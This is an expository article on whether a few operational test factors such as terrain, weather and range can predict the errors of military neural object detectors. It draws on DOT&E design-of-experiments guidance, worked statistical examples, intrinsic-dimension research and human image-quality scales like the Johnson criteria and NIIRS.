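# Whether a handful of operational factors can describe the inputs of perception models

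## Factors in operational tests and images in neural detectors

Operational testing is the trial of a military system before a government buys it in quantity. Soldiers, sailors or aircrew like the eventual users run the system in realistic conditions, and testers record how well it performs. Because no trial can cover every condition the system will meet in service, testers vary a handful of factors, such as range, weather and type of target, and infer from the results how the system would perform in the combinations they did not test. Testers have long used this method for radars, guns and aircraft. Armed forces now also use perception models, which are neural networks that find and classify objects in images. The input to such a network is an array of pixels, with no labels for range or weather, and the relationship between the testers' factors and the network's errors may be strong, weak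 or almost absent.

### Choosing what to vary

These trials use a statistical method called design of experiments. The *response* is the outcome that testers measure, such as the distance at which a radar first detects an aircraft. A *factor* is a condition that the test plan names and varies. The values a factor takes are its *levels*, and one combination of levels, such as a small target at low altitude with jamming on, is a *cell*.

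*Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) contains much of the American teaching material on the subject, in the form of course slides and case studies. It comes from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that oversees these trials. The course recommends factors that probably have a large effect and that testers can set at a reasonable cost. It also recommends numbers over labels, since altitudes of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 feet are more informative than "low", "medium" and "high". Testers hold the remaining conditions constant, let them vary and record them, or treat them as noise. Testers planning a trial of Apache helicopters treated weather and pilot skill as noise.

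An analysis that omits a relevant condition can be badly misleading. When the US Navy retested mine detection on its Virginia-class submarines, the average probability of detecting a mine seemed to have dropped since the first trial. Analysts then split the results by mine type, and the apparent drop disappeared, because the second minefield held a different mix of mines. The records included mine type, so the analysts could discover this.

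A small example from the same course shows what the analysis does with the data. A system faces slow and fast targets, with and without countermeasures, and each of the four cells gets three runs. The average detection ranges are:

| | Slow target | Fast target |
|---|---|---|
| With countermeasures | 1.37 | 3.20 |
| Without countermeasures | 6.27 | 4.00 |

Code the speed as S = +1 for slow and −1 for fast, and the countermeasures as C = +1 for present and −1 for absent. The four averages then correspond to one equation:

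detection range = 3.71 + 0.11 S − 1.43 C − 1.03 S·C

The first number is the overall average, the coefficients of S and C are the *main effects*, and the last term is the *interaction*. Speed has almost no main effect here, but it matters a good deal through its interaction with countermeasures. Without countermeasures, the system detects slow targets from farther away than fast ones, and with countermeasures the order reverses. A tester who compared only slow with fast targets would miss this reversal and conclude that speed hardly matters.

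The three runs per cell are *replication*. They show how much the outcome varies when every named factor stays the same, and testers compare an effect with that scatter to decide whether it is real. DOT&E's instructors pool the scatter from all four cells, which in this example narrows the confidence intervals by 25 to 50 percent. They state that pooling assumes the scatter is about equally large in every cell. The other safeguard is *randomization*, which means running the tests in random order. If a crew instead fires all its short-range shots first and improves with practice, long range will look better than it is.

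### The bet on sparse effects

A plan that runs every cell at least once is a *full factorial* design. Three factors at two levels each give eight cells, and one run in each cell lets the analyst separate eight quantities: the overall average, three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. Seven two-level factors need 128 runs, which few test budgets allow.

A *fractional factorial* design runs only a chosen subset of the possible factor combinations. For example, with three factors A, B and C, each coded +1 or −1, a tester might run only the four of the eight combinations in which the codes multiply to +1. In those runs C always equals A times B, so no analysis of them can separate the main effect of C from the interaction of A with B. The tester accepts this limitation by assuming that one of the two effects is negligible.

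*Common Test Designs*, DOT&E's short guide to choosing test designs, describes an assumption called "sparsity of effects": some of the main effects and low-order interactions dominate most systems. Designs that allow for two-way interactions are therefore typically adequate. For seven two-level factors, the average, the 7 main effects and the 21 two-way interactions make up 29 of the 128 quantities in the full model, and the tester assumes that the other 99 are close to zero.

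The guide also covers center points, which are runs at the middle of each numeric range that show whether a response curves between the extremes. Response surface designs fit that curve with squared terms. Combinatorial designs, common in software testing, cover many combinations in few runs to find failures, but do not support conclusions about cause and effect. When the budget is tight, the guide advises covering more of the operational space rather than repeating runs, and never dropping a factor to make room for repeats. This is sensible when runs in the same cell give similar results, but riskier when they don't, because a test with few repeats measures the variation within a cell poorly.

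A handful of operational factors can be enough to describe the conditions that affect a radar's performance, as a case study in DOT&E's appendices shows. In 1996 the US Navy tested the AN/SPY-1D(V), a shipboard air-search radar, at a site on land with simulated targets. The original approach called for 30 samples in each of 96 combinations of conditions, or 2,880 runs, which was too many for the time available. Luis Cortes of the Naval Surface Warfare Center later worked through a factorial design with 32 runs and five factors: the target's radar cross-section (how strongly it reflects), its altitude, jamming, sea state and the state of the transmitter. An equation with three main effects and one small interaction accounted for 95 percent of the variation in detection range.

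There is a physical reason to expect such a result: the radar range equation, which Cortes set beside the fitted one, contains a limited number of quantities, and detection range changes smoothly with each. For example, detection range grows with the fourth root of the target's cross-section. Several of the test factors are quantities in that equation or directly affect one. In a larger version of the design, with repeats and 192 runs, the share of variation explained by the fit fell to 79 percent. Most of the rest, 17 percent of the total, was scatter between runs at identical settings, so adding terms in the same factors would have explained little more.

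Sea state had no significant effect, which is odd for a radar that looks for low-flying targets over water. Cortes therefore suspected a problem with the simulation of sea clutter. That judgment relied on knowledge from outside the test data, but neural networks have no equivalent of the radar range equation against which to check a fit.

As with radars, the performance of guns and aircraft depends directly on range, speed and altitude, and a modest change in one of these usually makes a modest change in the outcome. In an example air-to-ground missile test with 16 runs, the analysis examined ten main effects and two-way interactions on miss distance, and only range, airspeed and their interaction stood out. Small samples can still miss real effects. When an early deployment cut the trial of the Army's Mobile Gun System from 22 missions to 16, the chance of detecting a terrain effect of one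 standard deviation fell from 51 to 28 percent.

The case studies also include the Maverick missile, whose H and K versions carry a black-and-white television camera. The missile's software tries to outline the target from its contrast with the background. When Air Force testers listed potential factors for a software upgrade, they represented everything around the vehicle in a scene with one factor, clutter, which had two levels, "Easy" and "Hard". The test matrix for the A-10 aircraft varied only the software version, the target's motion and the angle of attack, so it did not control clutter.

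### What a detector does with an image

A modern detector depends on the image in a far more complicated way than the Maverick's contrast tracker did. A color image of 1,280 by 720 pixels is a grid of about 2.8 million numbers, and the detector processes it through a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable weights. In a typical design, the first layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a large value where it matches a local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Later layers combine these values over wider areas into more complex patterns, which engineers call features. The last layers turn the features into a list of candidate objects, each with four numbers for the corners of a box, a class such as "tank" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A clean-up step usually removes duplicate boxes. Some newer detectors use attention,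 a mechanism that relates distant parts of the image to each other, but their inputs and outputs are the same.

The network learns its features during training. Developers repeatedly feed it images in which people have drawn the correct boxes, compute how far its output is from those boxes, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Any regularity in the training images that lowers the error can become a feature, including one that no tester would think to name.

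Much therefore depends on the training images. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, says they should be sound, meaning that each is a legitimate example of what the system will receive, and complete, meaning that together they cover all potential inputs. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because real scenes vary too much to collect them all and some events are rare.

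To score a detector, evaluators compare its boxes with the true ones. The usual measure is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 600 square pixels and the combined area is 1,000, so the ratio is 0.6. In many evaluations, a box of the right class counts as a hit if the ratio is at least 0.5, so this one would be a hit. Under a stricter threshold of 0.75, the same box would count as a false alarm and the vehicle as missed.

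The count also depends on how confident a detection must be before anyone acts on it. For example, a set of images might contain four tanks, and a detector might report five detections with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The first, second and fourth are hits. With a cutoff of 0.8, the detector finds two of the four tanks and raises no false alarms. With a cutoff of 0.5, it finds three and raises one false alarm. *Recall*, which is the same as detection probability, is the share of real targets found. It is 0.5 at the higher cutoff and 0.75 at the lower one. *Precision* is the share of detections that are correct, which is 1 at the higher cutoff and 0.75 at the lower one.

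Average precision summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall for one class. When the detections are ranked by confidence, the precision values at each newly found tank are 1, 1 and 0.75. The tank that the detector never finds contributes 0, so the mean over the four tanks is 0.69. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the precision-recall curve. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of average precision over all classes, and some benchmarks also average over several overlap limits.

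mAP is an awkward response variable for a designed experiment because it is calculated over a collection of images, so a single run has no mAP of its own, and because a drop in it can come from missed vehicles or from false alarms. Detection probability is easier to interpret, but each target yields only a hit or a miss, and estimating a probability from such data takes many trials. In a worked example from DOT&E's tutorials, detecting a ten-point shortfall from a required hit rate of 80 percent takes 55 missile shots, at 80 percent confidence and 80 percent power. A camera produces images faster than a range can fire missiles, but consecutive frames of one vehicle on one pass are so similar that a thousand of them may provide little more information than a few.

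### A drone that looks for armored vehicles

A realistic example of a perception model is a detector of armored vehicles that receives images from a drone's camera. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the congressional audit office, describes the Pentagon's Maven project as detecting objects in imagery and video. GAO's auditors also examined automatic target recognition, among other military uses.

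A plausible test plan has five factors: terrain (desert, forest or town), weather (clear sky, haze or rain), range (1, 2 or 3 km), target (tank or armored personnel carrier) and time (noon or dusk). These make 108 cells, one of which is a tank in the desert at noon, 2 km away under a clear sky. An equation with main effects and two-way interactions has 34 coefficients, so a fraction of the cells would be enough to fit it and predict detection probability in the rest, if sparsity of effects holds for a neural network.

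Some of these factors have effects on the image that are easy to calculate. If the camera's view is 350 meters wide at 2 km and 1,280 pixels across, a tank 7 meters long spans about 26 pixels. At 1 km it spans about 51. The effect of "desert" can't be calculated this way, because the label leaves open the color of the sand, the shrubs and wheel tracks, the dust on the hull and the direction of the shadow. Two images from the same cell match on all five factor levels but can have almost no pixel values in common. If the detector finds the tank in one and misses it in the other, the difference is *within-cell variation*. An image property that contributes to this variation but isn't on the list of factors is an *unnamed factor*.

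### What the Pentagon asks of test data

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in effect since December 9, 2024, contains the official rules for such a test. It concentrates on supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. The drone's detector is clearly within its scope.

The manual distinguishes four datasets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second, which comes from the same population. Developers and testers share the third, the test dataset, which is used to measure the finished model. The fourth, the independent test dataset, has no items in common with the others, and the testing organizations must withhold it from developers. It must represent operational conditions, account for spurious or erroneous inputs, and mix familiar kinds of examples with new ones. It should also grow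 over time.

Withholding test data stops developers from tuning a model to it. According to the National Academies, academic computer vision took the same precaution. The organizers of the PASCAL VOC challenge, an annual contest in object recognition and detection from 2005 to 2012, kept the answers for the test images from the public, and the larger ImageNet challenge followed their example. But secrecy doesn't broaden the range of conditions in the data. If a secret test set shows tanks only on pale sand at noon, it can't measure how a model performs on other terrain or at other times of day.

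The Department of Defense's manual is less definite about coverage. It requires testers to define the operational space, justify their conclusions across all of it, and set criteria for an adequate test. It gives two example criteria. One measures how similar the test data are to the training data, and the other checks which "feature interactions" are present or absent in the data compared with the operational environment. The second is similar to checking which cells of a factorial design have data, but the manual does not list the features, set a required value, or say whether a feature is a condition such as haze or a property of the image itself. It also warns that AI models commonly have "high but difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on operating conditions, which raises doubts about a method in which people list the important factors before the test begins.

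The manual has not been revised or replaced. As of July 2026, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official register of the Department of War (the name the Pentagon now publishes under), listed it with its original date and no change number. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 8, 2026, lists no revision of it. The log does list a companion for the earlier, developmental stage of testing, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025).

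The office that issued the manual, DOT&E, has changed much more. According to the watchdog group POGO, it lost over half its staff and cut the number of programs under its oversight from 251 to 152. On July 30, 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that members of Congress had demanded an explanation. Outsiders will find it harder to learn how tests of military detectors turn out, and much of the evidence about these detectors has to come from computer vision and automated driving.

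A tester with the drone and a withheld set of images can follow every rule in the manual and still not know whether the five factors (terrain, weather, range, target type and time of day) account for the detector's errors.

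## What it takes for a few factors to describe a detector's inputs

Suppose the drone's testers record the levels of all five factors for every image they collect. Call this record *z*. For example, one value of *z* is a tank in the desert at noon, 2 km away under a clear sky. Call the image *x*, and let *e* be the detector's error, which is 1 if it misses the tank and 0 if it finds it. The conditions in *z* limit which images the camera can produce, and the image alone determines what the detector reports. A factor can therefore affect the error only by changing the pixels.

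Someone who claims that the five factors describe the detector's inputs could mean any of three things:

- The factors predict the average error in a cell, including cells that nobody has tested.
- The factors predict which images the detector will fail on.
- Predictions from one site hold at another site with the same factor levels.

An official deciding whether to buy the drone may need only averages. An operator looking at an image with no boxes wants to know whether the detector has missed something in that image. An army that tests in one desert and fights in another needs the averages from the first to hold in the second.

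### Variation between cells and within them

A standard identity in statistics, the law of total variance, splits the variation in the error into two parts:

Var(e) = Var(E[e|z]) + E[Var(e|z)]

Here E[e|z] is the average error among the images in a cell, which is the cell's miss rate. Var(E[e|z]) is the variance of these miss rates across cells, weighted by how common each cell is. E[Var(e|z)] is the variance within each cell, averaged over the cells. The identity holds for every detector and every list of factors. Dividing Var(E[e|z]) by Var(e) gives the largest share of the variance that any equation in those factors could explain, however many interactions and squared terms it includes.

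A radar's receiver adds random noise, so two runs at identical settings can end differently. A trained detector with fixed weights is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same boxes, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. Once annotators have marked the true box, the image determines the error. All the variation in error within a cell therefore comes from differences between images, which come from the scene's content and noise in the camera's sensor.

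Testers can estimate the sensor's contribution by photographing a motionless scene many times in quick succession. If the detector finds the tank in some frames and misses it in others, sensor noise is the likely cause, because the content has not changed.

With hit-or-miss data, a factor can matter a lot and still explain only a small share of the variance. Suppose half of the images are taken at 1 km, where the detection probability is 0.9, and half at 2 km, where it is 0.7. The miss rate triples from 0.1 to 0.3. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the variance between the two ranges is 0.1² = 0.01, so range explains only about 6 percent of the total. A tester who knows the range can predict the average detection rate exactly but still have little idea which images will fail. Explaining little of the variance is thus a poor reason to reject factors as predictors of averages.

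### A cell with two backgrounds

Return to the tank in the desert at noon, and suppose that some of the ground is bare sand and some is scrub. The test plan doesn't distinguish them. Say the detector finds 98 percent of the tanks on sand and 50 percent of those in scrub. (These numbers are invented; measured background effects come later.) If 80 percent of the cell's images show sand, the detection probability for the cell is

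0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.884

The within-cell variance is 0.884 × 0.116 = 0.1025. The background contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.98 − 0.50)² = 0.0369 of it, or about 36 percent. The rest is variation among images with the same background, which might depend on where a shadow falls or whether a branch crosses the hull.

Scrub appears in a fifth of the images but accounts for 86 percent of the misses. Sending the scrub images to a human analyst could therefore catch most of the tanks that the detector misses, but someone who knew only the five named factors would have no reason to pick out those images.

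If the drone moves to another desert, where 40 percent of the images show sand and 60 percent show scrub, the detection probability falls to 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.692. Every named factor has the same level as before, and the detector performs as well on each background as it did at the first site. In this cell, the detection probability is 0.98 minus 0.48 times the share of images that show scrub, so a tester who had recorded the background could have predicted the drop from a vegetation map.

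For the averages to carry over, the cell must contain the same mix of images at both sites, or the mixes must differ only in ways that don't affect the error. Matching the factor levels doesn't guarantee either condition. Engineers call a change in the mix between development and use *domain shift*, and the National Academies list sensitivity to it among the weaknesses of AI-enabled systems. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on data from the new conditions, but testers must then evaluate the retrained model.

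### What random sampling guarantees

The strongest argument for operational factors doesn't require a complete list of them. If testers draw images at random from a cell's population, the share of hits is an unbiased estimate of the detection probability in that population, whatever the unnamed factors are. In the example, about a fifth of a random sample will show scrub, even if nobody notices that scrub matters. With 400 independent images, the standard error is √(0.1025/400), or about 1.6 percentage points. Pollsters use the same principle to estimate a party's vote share without knowing why people vote for it.

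Randomizing locations protects comparisons between cells, just as randomizing the order of runs does. If a crew happens to photograph tanks on sand at noon and in scrub at dusk, the detection probabilities will be 0.98 and 0.50, and the testers will wrongly attribute the difference to the light. If the crew assigns locations to times of day at random, both cells will average about 0.884 and the false effect of dusk will disappear.

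Naming the background would still let testers reach the same precision with 36 percent fewer images. They could fix the sample at 80 percent sand and 20 percent scrub, which would remove the background's contribution of 0.0369 from the variance of the estimate.

All this assumes that the images are independent, but drone flights produce them in clusters. Suppose a test yields 100 images from ten passes, and each pass flies over only one kind of ground. The standard error is then 6.6 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for 100 independent images. There is also an 11 percent chance that all ten passes fall on bare sand. The estimated detection probability would then be about 0.98, and the results would show no sign of a problem.

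Random sampling also supports conclusions only about the population sampled. With 1,000 independent images from the first desert, the 95 percent confidence interval for that desert runs from about 0.864 to 0.904. A million more images from there would narrow the interval, but only around a number that is 19 points too high for the second desert. To find out how well averages carry over from one site to another, testers need images from several sites. Once they have a modest number of images per site, adding sites is more informative than adding images.

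Testers have to interpolate to predict averages in untested cells, which requires a further assumption. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense office that oversees developmental testing, warns of "chaotic changes in response to small input variations" in machine learning systems and of the lack of a theory for interpolating between test points.

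This is a serious problem for predicting single images, but less so for averages. As the drone approaches a tank, the detector may find it, lose it and find it again from one frame to the next. Averaged over thousands of approaches, the detection probability can still rise smoothly if the mix of images changes gradually with range. Gradual change is plausible for range, since the tank covers more pixels as the drone gets closer, but less plausible for terrain, because there is no natural midpoint between desert and forest. Testers can check whether an interpolation worked by fitting regression models and testing the fit.

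### Why the pixel count settles nothing

Operational factors can seem far too few to cover the space of a detector's inputs. Five factors at three levels each make 3⁵ = 243 cells. Many detectors shrink their input to 640 by 640 pixels, and a color image of that size holds 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 values.

But the argument compares a number of combinations with a number of coordinates. It should compare five factors with 1,228,800 pixel values. That makes the factors look even less adequate, but it doesn't prove that five are too few, because pixel values don't vary independently. If someone photographs a blank wall while slowly turning up a lamp, each image has 1,228,800 values, but a single number, the lamp's brightness, is enough to describe it. Almost all combinations of pixel values look like static on an old television, and a camera pointed at a desert will never record them.

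The *intrinsic dimension* of the images that actually occur is the number of variables needed to describe them. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) defines it for a *manifold*, a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent inside a larger space. Near any point on a manifold of intrinsic dimension d, d coordinates are enough to give a position. A helix has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and the surface of a cylinder has 2, although both sit in three-dimensional space. The manifold hypothesis is that real data lie on or near a manifold of low dimension.

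Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this number for several well-known image collections. Their method uses the distances from each image to its nearest neighbors in the collection. In a space of high dimension, the nearest neighbors of a point all tend to be about equally far away. If T₁, …, Tₖ are the distances to the k nearest neighbors, in increasing order, the estimate at that point is

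d = 1 / average of log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) over j = 1, …, k − 1

For example, distances of 8, 9 and 10 give a dimension of about 6, while distances of 9.6, 9.8 and 10 give about 33. Pope and colleagues then combined the estimates from many images.

Estimates for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by the object they show, ranged from 26 to 43 dimensions, depending on k, although each image had 150,528 pixel values. Estimates for MS-COCO, a collection widely used to train and score object detectors, ranged from 22 to 37.

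Pope and colleagues also found that the pixel count had little effect on how hard a task was to learn. They trained networks to distinguish two dog breeds in computer-generated images. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels on a side, which multiplies the number of pixel values by 256, hardly changed how many training images the networks needed. Raising the intrinsic dimension from 16 to 128 did increase the number of training images needed.

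If a detector's inputs really had 43 dimensions, describing them with five factors would no longer look hopeless, but five would still look like too few. A full factorial design with 43 two-level factors has about 8.8 trillion cells, but under sparsity of effects, an equation with main effects and two-way interactions would need only 947 coefficients. However, these 43 coordinates have no names, and nobody knows how to set any of them on a test range.

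### How reliable the estimates are

The true figures are probably much higher. Tests that Pope and colleagues ran on images from a generator with 128 adjustable inputs had already suggested this. They set some inputs to zero and left the rest free, so the intrinsic dimension could be no higher than the number of free inputs. With 10 free inputs, the estimates for one dog breed settled near 10. With 64, they ranged from 20 to 32, and they were almost the same with all 128. The images may have varied in fewer ways than the free inputs allowed, so these results alone don't show how large the error was.

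In a more telling experiment, they added random noise with 2,560 dimensions to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, so the result must have had a dimension of at least 2,560. The method gave estimates between 136 and 197. Pope and colleagues attributed the shortfall to a lack of samples.

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, estimated intrinsic dimension using a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Adding a little noise to an image moves it off the manifold, and the correction the model computes points back almost at right angles to the manifold. The researchers collected corrections for many noisy copies and counted the independent directions that lead off the manifold. The remaining directions run along it, and their number is the intrinsic dimension.

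On artificial images with a true dimension of 100, this method gave 98 and 100, while the nearest-neighbor method gave between 34 and 40. On the handwritten-digit collection MNIST, the new estimates ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. The nearest-neighbor method gave 13 or 14 for the whole collection. As a check, Stanczuk and colleagues trained networks to compress the digits into a fixed number of values and reconstruct them. Reconstruction was still improving quickly at 14 values and leveled off near the new estimate. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes the older figures for image collections as severe underestimates.

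However, diffusion models have not produced a reliable estimate of the intrinsic dimension of ordinary photographs. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, developed a much faster estimator and got about 130 for MNIST, but on images their results depended heavily on the type of network they used. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, proved that the estimator's formula is correct for curved manifolds if the model is perfectly trained and the noise approaches zero. Real models have small errors that add up over thousands of directions.

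Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, showed that estimates of intrinsic dimension can be badly wrong. The test data had 3,072 values per item, as many as a 32 by 32 color image, and true dimensions of 10, 80 and 200. The estimator from Kamkari and colleagues was off by 1,241 on average. Osada's own method, which discards the directions leading off the manifold before counting dimensions, was off by about 5. But Osada cautions that it is unclear whether a model trained on complex real data captures the geometry well enough. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) calls direct estimation for natural images difficult and uses synthetic images instead.

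There may not be a single correct number of dimensions. Kamkari and colleagues point out that the number depends on scale. A thin ring has a two-dimensional surface up close but looks like a one-dimensional circle from far away. In a photograph, sensor noise varies separately in every pixel, so at the finest scale the dimension approaches the pixel count. The dimension also varies from image to image. When Osada ranked photographs by estimated dimension, those with plain backgrounds and smooth gradients ranked lowest, and those full of fine texture and clutter ranked highest. By that measure, images of bare sand and of scrub would probably differ a great deal, although they belong to the same cell.

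*Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) raises a more basic doubt about the manifold hypothesis, which fails when variables are independent. Small patches of an image have a simple structure, but distant parts may vary almost independently, and their dimensions then add up. For example, a desert scene might contain a hundred shrubs, each with two position coordinates, a size and a shade. The shrubs alone add 400 dimensions that the word "desert" does not specify.

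The images within a cell very likely vary in hundreds of ways, though this is a tiny fraction of 1,228,800. Whether that matters depends on the detector. Suppose a detector finds every tank more than 30 pixels long and misses all the others. Range and target type would predict nearly all of its errors, even if the images had a thousand dimensions. Suppose instead that the images have only six dimensions, five of them named, and the detector's errors depend entirely on the sixth. If the sixth varies independently of the others, the named factors would explain none of the errors. To find out which case a real detector resembles, testers have to run it on many different images from the same cell.

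## Resolution scales made for human observers

Like the drone's testers, the engineers who designed night sights and reconnaissance cameras in the twentieth century could not try every combination of range, haze, lens and target, so they looked for a single number that measured how much detail of a target reached the observer. They fitted their scales to human eyes. If such a number also predicted a neural detector's errors, testers could replace several factors with one and apply results from one camera to another.

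### Cycles across a target

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, described targets in terms of black and white bars. One black bar and the white bar beside it make a *cycle*. The finest bar pattern that an observer can still make out through a sight determines how many *resolved cycles* fit across the target. Johnson reported how many of them gave a group of observers a 50 percent chance of completing each of four tasks. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, list these values and those of ACQUIRE, a model from 1990 that measures the target in two dimensions instead of one:

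| Task | Johnson | ACQUIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (something of military interest is there) | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Orientation (which way it is facing) | 1.4 | – |
| Classification (the broad class of vehicle) | – | 1.5 |
| Recognition (for example, a tank or a jeep) | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Identification (which kind of tank) | 6.4 | 6.0 |

A neural detector that returns the class "tank" is performing Johnson's recognition task, which is much harder than detection in Johnson's sense.

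Johnson's values were rough, with margins of 20 to 25 percent, and nobody expected them to be used outside the Night Vision Equipment Branch. But they became the basis of most target acquisition models for the next 50 years. Many engineers know them only as the rule that a target must cover four pixels in the image to be detected (four *pixels on target*). Sjaardema and colleagues complain that people forget the conditions attached to this rule.

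In 1974 Johnson and a colleague, Lawson, published a curve that turns cycles into a probability. If N is the number of resolved cycles and N₅₀ is the number that gives a 50 percent chance, then

P = (N/N₅₀)^E / (1 + (N/N₅₀)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7 (N/N₅₀)

Half of N₅₀ gives a probability of 11 percent, and twice N₅₀ gives 94 percent. For example, the side view of a tank 7 meters long and 2.4 meters high has an area of 16.8 square meters. The square root is 4.1 meters, which covers 15 pixels in the drone's camera at 2 km. A cycle takes at least two pixels, so at most 7.5 cycles fit across that length. With ACQUIRE's values, the curve gives a 98 percent chance of recognition and a 69 percent chance of identification. At 4 km, the chance of recognition falls to 69 percent.

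Johnson's original paper did not account for *clutter*, the vegetation and other objects that can hide a target or look like one. Schmieder and Weathersby reported in 1983 that N₅₀ for detection was 0.5 cycles in low clutter and 2.5 in high clutter. Terrain type is a poor guide to the effect of clutter. In a 1970 experiment, the share of observers who found the target was about 20 percent higher in foliage than on sand, although most people would probably expect the opposite.

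A 2005 model called Detect05 included clutter in the formula itself:

N₅₀ = 0.75 C [(C/ΔT)² + 1]

Here ΔT is the temperature difference between the target and its background, as a thermal camera measures it, and C runs from 1 for low clutter to 2.7 for high clutter. When ΔT is 4 kelvin, N₅₀ is 0.80 cycles in low clutter and 2.95 in high clutter. Clutter has proved hard to measure, and users of these models have often judged its level by eye.

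### The Targeting Task Performance metric

Johnson's scale depends on the finest visible bar pattern and ignores how clearly an observer sees the coarser ones. Its successor, the US Army's Targeting Task Performance (TTP) metric, adds up the contributions of coarse and fine detail. Zhang, Martino and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization*, give the formula as

TTP = ∫ √(c / CTF(ξ)) dξ

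Its terms are as follows:

- ξ is the spatial frequency, or the fineness of the detail, in cycles per milliradian. A milliradian is the angle that an object 1 meter wide takes up at a distance of 1 km.
- c is the target's contrast, √((μₜ − μ_b)² + σₜ²) / (μₜ + μ_b), where μₜ and μ_b are the average brightness of the target and the background, and σₜ is the spread of brightness within the target.
- CTF(ξ) is the contrast threshold, the lowest contrast at which an average observer can see bars of frequency ξ with this equipment. It equals the threshold of the naked eye divided by the modulation transfer function (MTF), which is the share of contrast that the camera and display preserve at that frequency.

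The integral covers all frequencies at which the target's contrast is above the threshold. Multiplying the result by the target's angular size gives the number of resolved cycles:

V = (s/R) × TTP

Here s is the square root of the target's visible area in meters, and R is the range in kilometers. The probability of detection is then

P = (V/V₅₀)^E / (1 + (V/V₅₀)^E), where E = 1.51 + 0.24 (V/V₅₀)

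V₅₀ is the number of cycles at which observers succeed half the time, and it has to be measured for each task. The curve is less steep than Johnson's, reaching a success probability of only 80 percent at twice V₅₀.

The formula represents the background only by its average brightness. A tank would therefore have the same V against bare sand as against scrub of the same average brightness, so any difference between the two cases would have to come from a different V₅₀.

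To test the metric, Zhang and colleagues photographed towers around Orlando, Florida, from a Jeep. One camera recorded near infrared (reflected light just beyond visible red), and the other recorded long-wave infrared (mostly heat radiation). They showed 150 images containing 145 towers to 11 people, who clicked on every tower they saw.

Range alone predicted little because the towers differed in size and trees or buildings hid parts of many of them. The researchers found a clear trend when they used the apparent size of the visible part instead. The fitted V₅₀ was 6.7 cycles for long-wave infrared and 5.5 for near infrared, and the curves explained 94 and 91 percent of the variance, respectively. However, the researchers fitted the curves to the means of groups of towers with similar values of V, so differences between towers in the same group did not lower these percentages.

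The metric also accounts for some of the effects of weather. According to the fitted model, Florida's humid air transmitted only 23 percent of the long-wave signal per kilometer, compared with 75 percent of the near-infrared signal. Over 2 km, the figures fall to 5 percent and 56 percent. A test plan would treat "humid" as a single level, but humidity affects the two cameras very differently, and a contrast calculation includes that difference.

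But at large values of V, where the task should have been easiest, people consistently found fewer towers than the curve predicted, especially in near infrared. The curve predicts a detection rate of 97 percent at four times V₅₀. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to clutter and objects that resemble towers, such as telephone poles and light posts. Better resolution doesn't necessarily help, because it also makes the poles easier to see.

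The same team had trained a neural detector, YOLOv4, on 264 long-wave images. In footage from a moving vehicle, it missed 49 of 157 towers, most of which had trees or power cables in front of or behind them. For towers clear of trees and cables, its average confidence exceeded the human detection probability beyond about 1.1 km. This suggests that the detector handled low contrast better than people did, although a confidence score is not a detection probability.

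A human detection rate of 60 percent for one tower can mean that some people saw it and others didn't. But a trained detector is deterministic, so a detection probability of 60 percent can only describe a group of images. If those images all have the same V, something other than V must separate the hits from the misses.

### Rating a whole image

*Relating Strategic and Tactical Intelligence Image Quality Metrics* (Adelizzi and Koretsky, 2018) explains that tactical units in the US military use the TTP metric, whereas strategic intelligence agencies use the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS). With NIIRS, analysts rate an entire image from 0 to 9 by what they could do with it. In the *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*, a visible-light image rated 1 is good enough to detect a medium-sized port, one rated 6 to tell a sedan from a station wagon, and one rated 9 to read a truck's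 registration number. An infrared image rated 5 is good enough to detect armored vehicles in a revetment (a parking place with earth walls), and one rated 6 to tell warm tanks from warm armored personnel carriers.

The General Image Quality Equation (GIQE) predicts the rating from measurements of the image. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency released version 5 in 2015. Valenzuela and Reyes (2019), in *Comparative Study of the Different Versions of the General Image Quality Equation*, give it in metric units, with logarithms to base 10:

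NIIRS = 4.274 − 3.32 log GSD + 3.32 [1 − exp(−1.9/SDNR)] log RER − 2.0 (log RER)⁴ − 1.8/SDNR

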